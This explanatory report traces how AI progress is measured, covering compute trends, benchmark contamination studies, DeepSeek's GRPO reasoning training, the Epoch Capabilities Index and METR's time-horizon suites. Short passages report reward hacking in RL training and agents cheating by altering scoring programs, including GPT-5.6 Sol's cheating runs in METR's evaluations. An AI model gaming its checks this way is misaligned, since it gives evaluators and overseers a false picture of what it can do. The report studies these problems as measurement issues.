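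Some of the catch-up rate comes from using more compute when the model answers. Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a catch-up rate of about 40x a year. But it wrote far more tokens per answer, which made it more expensive to run.

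Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied that the method overstates progress, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks. He also noticed that the results were unstable, ranging from 2x to about 30,000x a year depending on the score level. He first blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the objection when Scher removed them and still got 16x and 44x. Shah agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, so the two disagreed less than readers might assume from the headline number.

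Efficiency gains may depend on scale, though all three estimates treat the two as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured in logarithms, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which modern language models use. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla correction. Both changes help more at larger scales. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes the experiments, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the largest experiments used only 10^18.

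If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that help more as compute grows, and efficiency gains would slow if compute stopped growing. Ho thinks better training data also accounts for much of the progress. His best guess for the overall rate is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

With those reservations, the simplest pair to multiply is Epoch AI's figure for training compute and the 2024 estimate of efficiency:

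5 × 3 = 15x more effective compute per year

Effective compute would then double about every three months. The catch-up rate doesn't belong in this calculation, because it describes how little compute others need to catch up with the leaders.

Ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so even a 15-fold increase produces a modest gain. In the 2025 model, using 5 times as much training compute each year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to an AI system's ability, and better methods add about 0.30. Together they add 0.57, close to the 0.55 a year that the best systems actually gained, which suggests that compute and better methods contributed about equally. The match shows that the figures are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them, because Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods from the same ability scores. Their range for that contribution is also wide,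 at 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

### Memory or reasoning

All of this assumes that higher scores reflect greater ability. Critics suspected that contamination was inflating the scores. GSM8K was an obvious benchmark to check because its problems were public and OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the benchmark's training set, though not its test problems.

The most direct check is to write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote for the data company Scale AI without help from language models. Harder problems could also lower scores, so the team tried to make the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K by matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new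 one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorized it, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had instead trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that scored highest on the benchmark.

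Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. The leading models may have done well because their developers were more careful about contamination, or because the models had learned to solve such problems in general. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

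In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by altering existing problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but keeping the reasoning the same. In the leaking-tank problem, for example, the tank might hold 180 litres instead of 240. They gave the resulting 50 tests of 100 problems each to 25 models.

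Most models did worse on the altered problems than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was towards the high end of the range of scores on the altered problems, or above it. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Scores fell further when the problems had more steps, and fell by up to 65% when the team added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as the tank being 10% wider than the previous one. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of "genuine logical reasoning".

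Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone could explain the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasize between their 50 tests. The gap between the best and worst results was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-problem test, and its best and worst results out of 50 would typically be about 18 points apart. This estimate is rough, since chance produces less variation when some problems are much easier than others.

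The fall in average scores is better evidence, though it does not prove memorization. All the models faced the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the altered versions, nearly every model would score lower on the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges to limit this problem. Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that tests that only change numbers cover a tiny part of the possible problems.

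Getting distracted by irrelevant details is a real weakness, since users' questions often contain them. But it doesn't mean the models can't reason, and people make the same kind of mistake. Together, the two studies suggest that memorization inflated some smaller models' scores by several points but explains little of the improvement in the best models.

Either test would be hard to repeat usefully on the models of 2025 and 2026. The best models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, which leaves little room to detect a drop on similar problems. Scale AI also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, which would open it to contamination too.

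## Late 2024 to 2025: models trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI went further by using reinforcement learning (RL) to train o1 to reason well. In RL, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models.

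OpenAI kept the details of its method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### How DeepSeek trained its model

DeepSeek started with a large model that had gone through pretraining and nothing else. It then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition mathematics question or a programming puzzle.
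2. A script scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running the program on a set of tests. It also gives a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, labelled parts.
3. A formula turns each score into an "advantage", which measures how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

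The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Four attempts at the leaking-tank problem can show how this works. If we ignore the reward for layout, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
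|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 (ignores the leak) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 20 (correct) | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 16 (ignores the leak) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 13.3 (adds the leak to the inflow) | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. If three of the four attempts had been correct, each of those would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the most influence. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so an attempt that reaches 20 by luck is reinforced as much as one that reasons soundly. The method relies on sound reasoning producing more right answers over many problems.

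To update the model, GRPO compares the probability of each attempt under the adjusted model with its probability under the model that wrote it. If ρ_i is the ratio of the two, training tries to maximize the group's average of:

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely adds nothing to the objective. This keeps one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for that difference. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

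If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is about 19%. RL therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different problems. DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on AIME, the American mathematics competition that the OTIS Mock AIME problems imitate. The model's average score on the 2024 exams rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

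The attempts also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model checked its work and changed its approach more often, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, the attempts' length and accuracy both jumped.

This first model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples before RL, a reward for keeping to one language, and further training on general tasks. Many of those tasks have no answer key, so in the last stage DeepSeek used neural networks trained to predict which answers are better. It limited their rewards for general quality to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward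 hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task better. For the same reason, it had not used such networks on mathematics and code. RL is therefore easier to scale up on tasks with checkable answers than on those where quality is a matter of judgement.

### More computation per answer

Training is one way to improve a reasoning model's answers. Another is inference compute, the computation a model spends while answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes a chart for each, and o1's accuracy on AIME rises steadily in both. Both charts have logarithmic axes for compute, so a straight line on them means:

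accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(compute)

If b is 10 percentage points, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes ten times the compute, and raising it from 50% to 70% takes a hundred times. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that such charts look like healthy progress because the logarithmic axis hides how fast the required compute is growing. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so the line can't continue indefinitely.

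A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by making more attempts. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. The vote added 9 points for 64 times the compute, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Using a trained scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised the score to 93%.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limit as the human contestants. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 if those 50 had been chosen at random from its attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no method for choosing among its attempts, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Like Codex in 2021, the model produced many more correct programs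 than it was able to identify as correct.

### The results that changed minds

The gains from GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier model, to o1 were very large for a single generation.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 74% |
| MATH | 60% | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 51% | 77% |
| – physics questions | 60% | 93% |
| – chemistry questions | 40% | 65% |
| – biology questions | 62% | 69% |
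| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten | 11% | 89% |

The exam scores are for one attempt, and OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% elsewhere on the same page. OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 outscored them, though OpenAI added that this doesn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Within science, the gain was 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. Long reasoning probably helps more with a calculation than with a fact the model doesn't know. In OpenAI's comparison of open-ended answers, people strongly preferred o1-preview for coding and mathematics but not for some writing tasks.

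DeepSeek's results four months later showed that another company could get a similar AIME score with a fairly simple, published method.

The result that surprised people most was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles described earlier. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. The best scores for OpenAI's general models had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, described o1's scores as modest.

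In December 2024, OpenAI had the foundation test a preview of its next model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results on a set of 100 puzzles that are not public:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher, which is again a gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time of the test, so ARC Prize has since revised the model's costs.

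ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks, but said o3 was not human-level general AI and still failed some very easy puzzles. The result also called for caution because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company had tested a version without that training. ARC Prize guessed that o3 used a second model to help it search through lines of reasoning, and that such systems depended on reasoning examples written by people. A month later, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn long, self-correcting reasoning in mathematics without such examples.

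The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and had less compute available. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Unlike the preview, this version was not trained directly on the puzzles, but the two differed in too many other ways to tell how much that training had helped the preview.

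Later models have made the question less important. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. The benchmark is therefore saturated, and ARC Prize has moved on to harder versions.

### The index from GPT-4 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how these models changed the broader trend. These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026:

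| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
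| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record rose by about 4 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and by more than 32 in the two years after that.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for the date when the pace changed, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit was two straight lines meeting on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x. Two lines fit the data better than one in 90% of random resamplings, even after a penalty for the more complex model.

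### Do reasoning models explain the speed-up?

The dates seem to count against it, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and the 90% interval for the change of pace ends earlier, on 19 August.

But Epoch AI's method required the two lines to meet, which can misdate a sudden jump. In the 2026 data, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other (137.3 versus about 132.6). The reasoning line rises about 14 points a year and the other about 6, so if extended backwards they would cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. Requiring the lines to meet can therefore make a jump in September look like a change in slope in the spring.

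Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more directly. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checks how well they predict the later part. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: ECI, METR's time horizons (which also began doubling faster), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models brought a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't establish the exact shape of the trend.

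DeepSeek built R1 and DeepSeek-V3 from the same pretrained model, so comparing them provides a check that doesn't depend on fitting trends. V3 came out in December 2024 with an ECI of 133.1, and R1 followed less than a month later with 139.7. Epoch AI estimates in its data notes that the extra training for reasoning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. By Ho and colleagues' formula relating ability to compute, adding that much to pretraining would have raised the ECI by less than one point. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, though it also used more computation per answer.

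Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, because models without it also began improving faster. The record for non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 over the next eleven months, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The single slope of 6 points a year hides this change. Part of the acceleration may be a recovery from the slow year after GPT-4. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also blurred, since developers were using more RL in general at the time, including on models that didn't reason at length.

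The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's test, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers had not been training them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are hard to check.

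### Whether RL teaches anything new

Some researchers doubt that RL gives a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on checkable problems. They found that the original models could already produce the solutions the trained models wrote, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on.

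This can happen while scores rise. Suppose that before RL, a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Average success with 100 attempts | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on its first attempt, but the original could solve more problems if someone checked a hundred of its answers to each one. This is plausible because GRPO can only strengthen solutions that already appear in the group of sampled answers. Yue and colleagues found that six RL methods had similar limits. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers could add reasoning patterns that the original model lacked.

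The finding matters for forecasting because it would mean that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. But on long problems, a model can be "already able to produce" a solution and still almost never produce it. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a million. Raising the rate to 95% per step increases that to about one in three, which turns an ability the model had only in principle into one people can use.

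The limit may also depend on how developers choose problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting point if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. The likely reason is that under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate above zero, which lets RL improve it further. Yue and colleagues presented their result as a failing of current methods, not as proof that RL can do no better.

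### How long RL can keep growing

A separate worry is that developers got a one-time gain by spending more on a kind of training they had neglected. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* examines signs that o3 used ten times as much reasoning training as o1. Epoch AI's data notes put RL at about 10% of pretraining compute for o3, and at somewhere between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Increases of that size are cheap only while RL is a small part of the total:

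| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| Increase in the total from the previous column | – | 9% | 82% | 450% |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together don't quite double total training compute. The third multiplies it by 5.5, slightly more than training compute typically grows in a year. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Since accuracy rises with the logarithm of RL compute, it should then improve more slowly.

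*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post, predicts on these grounds that progress will return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It also cites Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who thinks inference compute has been the main driver of recent gains. If he is right, the gains are expensive to sustain, because users pay for inference every time they run the model. The post argues that the progress made during the fast period would last even if the pace slows, since two years of it would leave models about two years ahead of the old trend.

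The predicted slowdown had not appeared in ECI by mid-2026. The record rose by 7.4 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because six months is a short period and the 90% intervals around the two scores are about four and six points wide.

By then, some observers were asking whether AI progress was accelerating. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) examines Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared to make six months of progress in two months on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. An outside estimate put the model at about 161 on the public index, close to the existing trend. Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for the apparent jump are chance, Anthropic catching up with competitors, or an unusually large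 training run. He also estimates that Anthropic's coding tools can do an hour of a programmer's work for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If that is right, developers could spend much more on inference for such tasks before cost became the limit.

The argument about budgets is right that RL spending cannot keep growing tenfold every few months. But it depends on each unit of RL compute continuing to produce about the same improvement. Better problems, better scoring and more efficient methods could offset some of the slowdown, as the Chinchilla correction did for pretraining.

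### Harder puzzles

Reasoning models also seemed to fail when problems got harder. ARC Prize noticed in its April 2025 tests that o3's quicker answers were more often right, and that its wrong answers tended to use more tokens. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because hard puzzles take longer and are also easier to get wrong.

In June 2025, Apple researchers, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, made a stronger claim in the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that become harder with more pieces, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for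 more. Giving them the solution method did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Critics objected to how the researchers had scored the puzzles. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, so the longest solutions would not fit within their output limits. Some larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. Critics also found that models could write a short program that prints the correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that the models knew the method.

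Even without a length limit, a small, steady error rate would make accuracy collapse on long puzzles. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of listing all 1,023 without a mistake and almost no chance of listing 32,767. The Apple results are therefore poor evidence that the models cannot reason, but better evidence that models without tools make too many small errors to carry out very long procedures. That is a serious limitation in a system meant to work for hours without supervision.

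## 2025 and 2026: measuring progress by the length of tasks

By 2025, developers were selling agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to finish a job. An agent might search a large program for a bug, fix it and run the tests. Benchmarks made of short questions give little idea of how long a job an agent can handle. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring this directly, in hours of human work.

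### From human working times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, cover programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert eight hours each. A program scores every task.

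METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes the procedure:

1. METR hires people with relevant skills to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours.
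2. METR connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on each task.
3. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

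One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula from the first section, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index infers difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR bases it on how long people take. Time horizons therefore have a unit that readers can understand, although that unit also makes them easy to misread.

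A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs in a row. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could go to 1,000 different people. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

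### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the first set of tasks, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

(289 / 27)^b = 4

b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes:

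odds = (289 / 480)^0.585 ≈ 0.74

chance of success = 0.74 / 1.74 ≈ 43%

The same calculation works for any task length. The first five tasks below are examples from Kwa and colleagues. The percentages come from the fitted curve, not from Opus 4.5's results on those tasks.

| Task | Human time | Chance for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 96% |
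| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 88% |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 72% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 43% |
| Any task the length of a working week | 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so a model with a horizon of almost five hours would still fail about one in eight tasks that take nine minutes, and would complete more than one in five that take a week. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who needs reliable results. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the formula, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

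Retrying a failed task also may not help, even when a model has a 50% chance of success at that task length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The first paper and Time Horizon 1.1

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. Leaving out the single-step tasks and using only models from 2023 onwards changed the growth rate by no more than 11%. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

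In January 2026, METR published new estimates under the name Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models, and these are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | First suite (TH1) | TH1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
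| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting date:

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 values for models before 2023 |
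| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down both columns, which suggests that progress did speed up. The columns differ because METR changed the test. On the first suite, the horizon doubled 4.7 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about once every six months. On the second, it doubled 5.9 times between the same two models, or about once every five months, because GPT-4's value fell and GPT-5's rose.

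The new doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, is inside the interval around the old estimate. But that interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 131-day figure therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

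METR also switched harnesses, which mattered less. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran in both harnesses had nearly the same horizons in each.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The January values for the latest models are therefore somewhat too high and can't be combined in one series with later estimates. The correction makes little difference overall, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about five weeks.

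### The measurements reach the top of the scale

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's corrected estimate of its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

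The interval stretches much further upwards than downwards because METR had few tasks hard enough to set an upper limit. To find where a model's success rate falls through 50%, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The figures in Lee's article also show how uncertain an estimate of the pace is when it rests on a single new model. METR's chart then put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three hours. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, six months later, implies two doublings, or one every three months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about seven months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks. People who saw a dramatic acceleration in this one result had no good way to distinguish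 it from the original trend.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. Some commentators treated the result as a measurement of about 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the online excitement, including suggestions that AI was "taking off". The result is only a lower limit, which doesn't establish how fast the model reached that level, so it shouldn't be treated as an ordinary data point when calculating the doubling time.

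Another problem is that agents can cheat, for example by altering the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs on eight-hour tasks but cheats in 20 of them, and its curve is as steep as Opus 4.5's.

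| How the evaluator treats the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as successes | 60% | 16 hours |
| Leaves them out | 50% (40 of 80) | 8 hours |
| Counts them as failures | 40% | 4 hours |

None of these options is obviously right. Counting the runs as successes rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may have had no reason to try. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat more when they are stuck. The shallow curve makes the problem worse, since a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate can double or halve the horizon.

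### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from a new suite, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence about models' ability to do AI research. They add in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

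The additions include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also include more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement, and models did worse on the open-ended tasks than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

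METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Both articles say four months, which makes the new figure look like a small change. Four months is closer to the rate METR later found for models released since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months).

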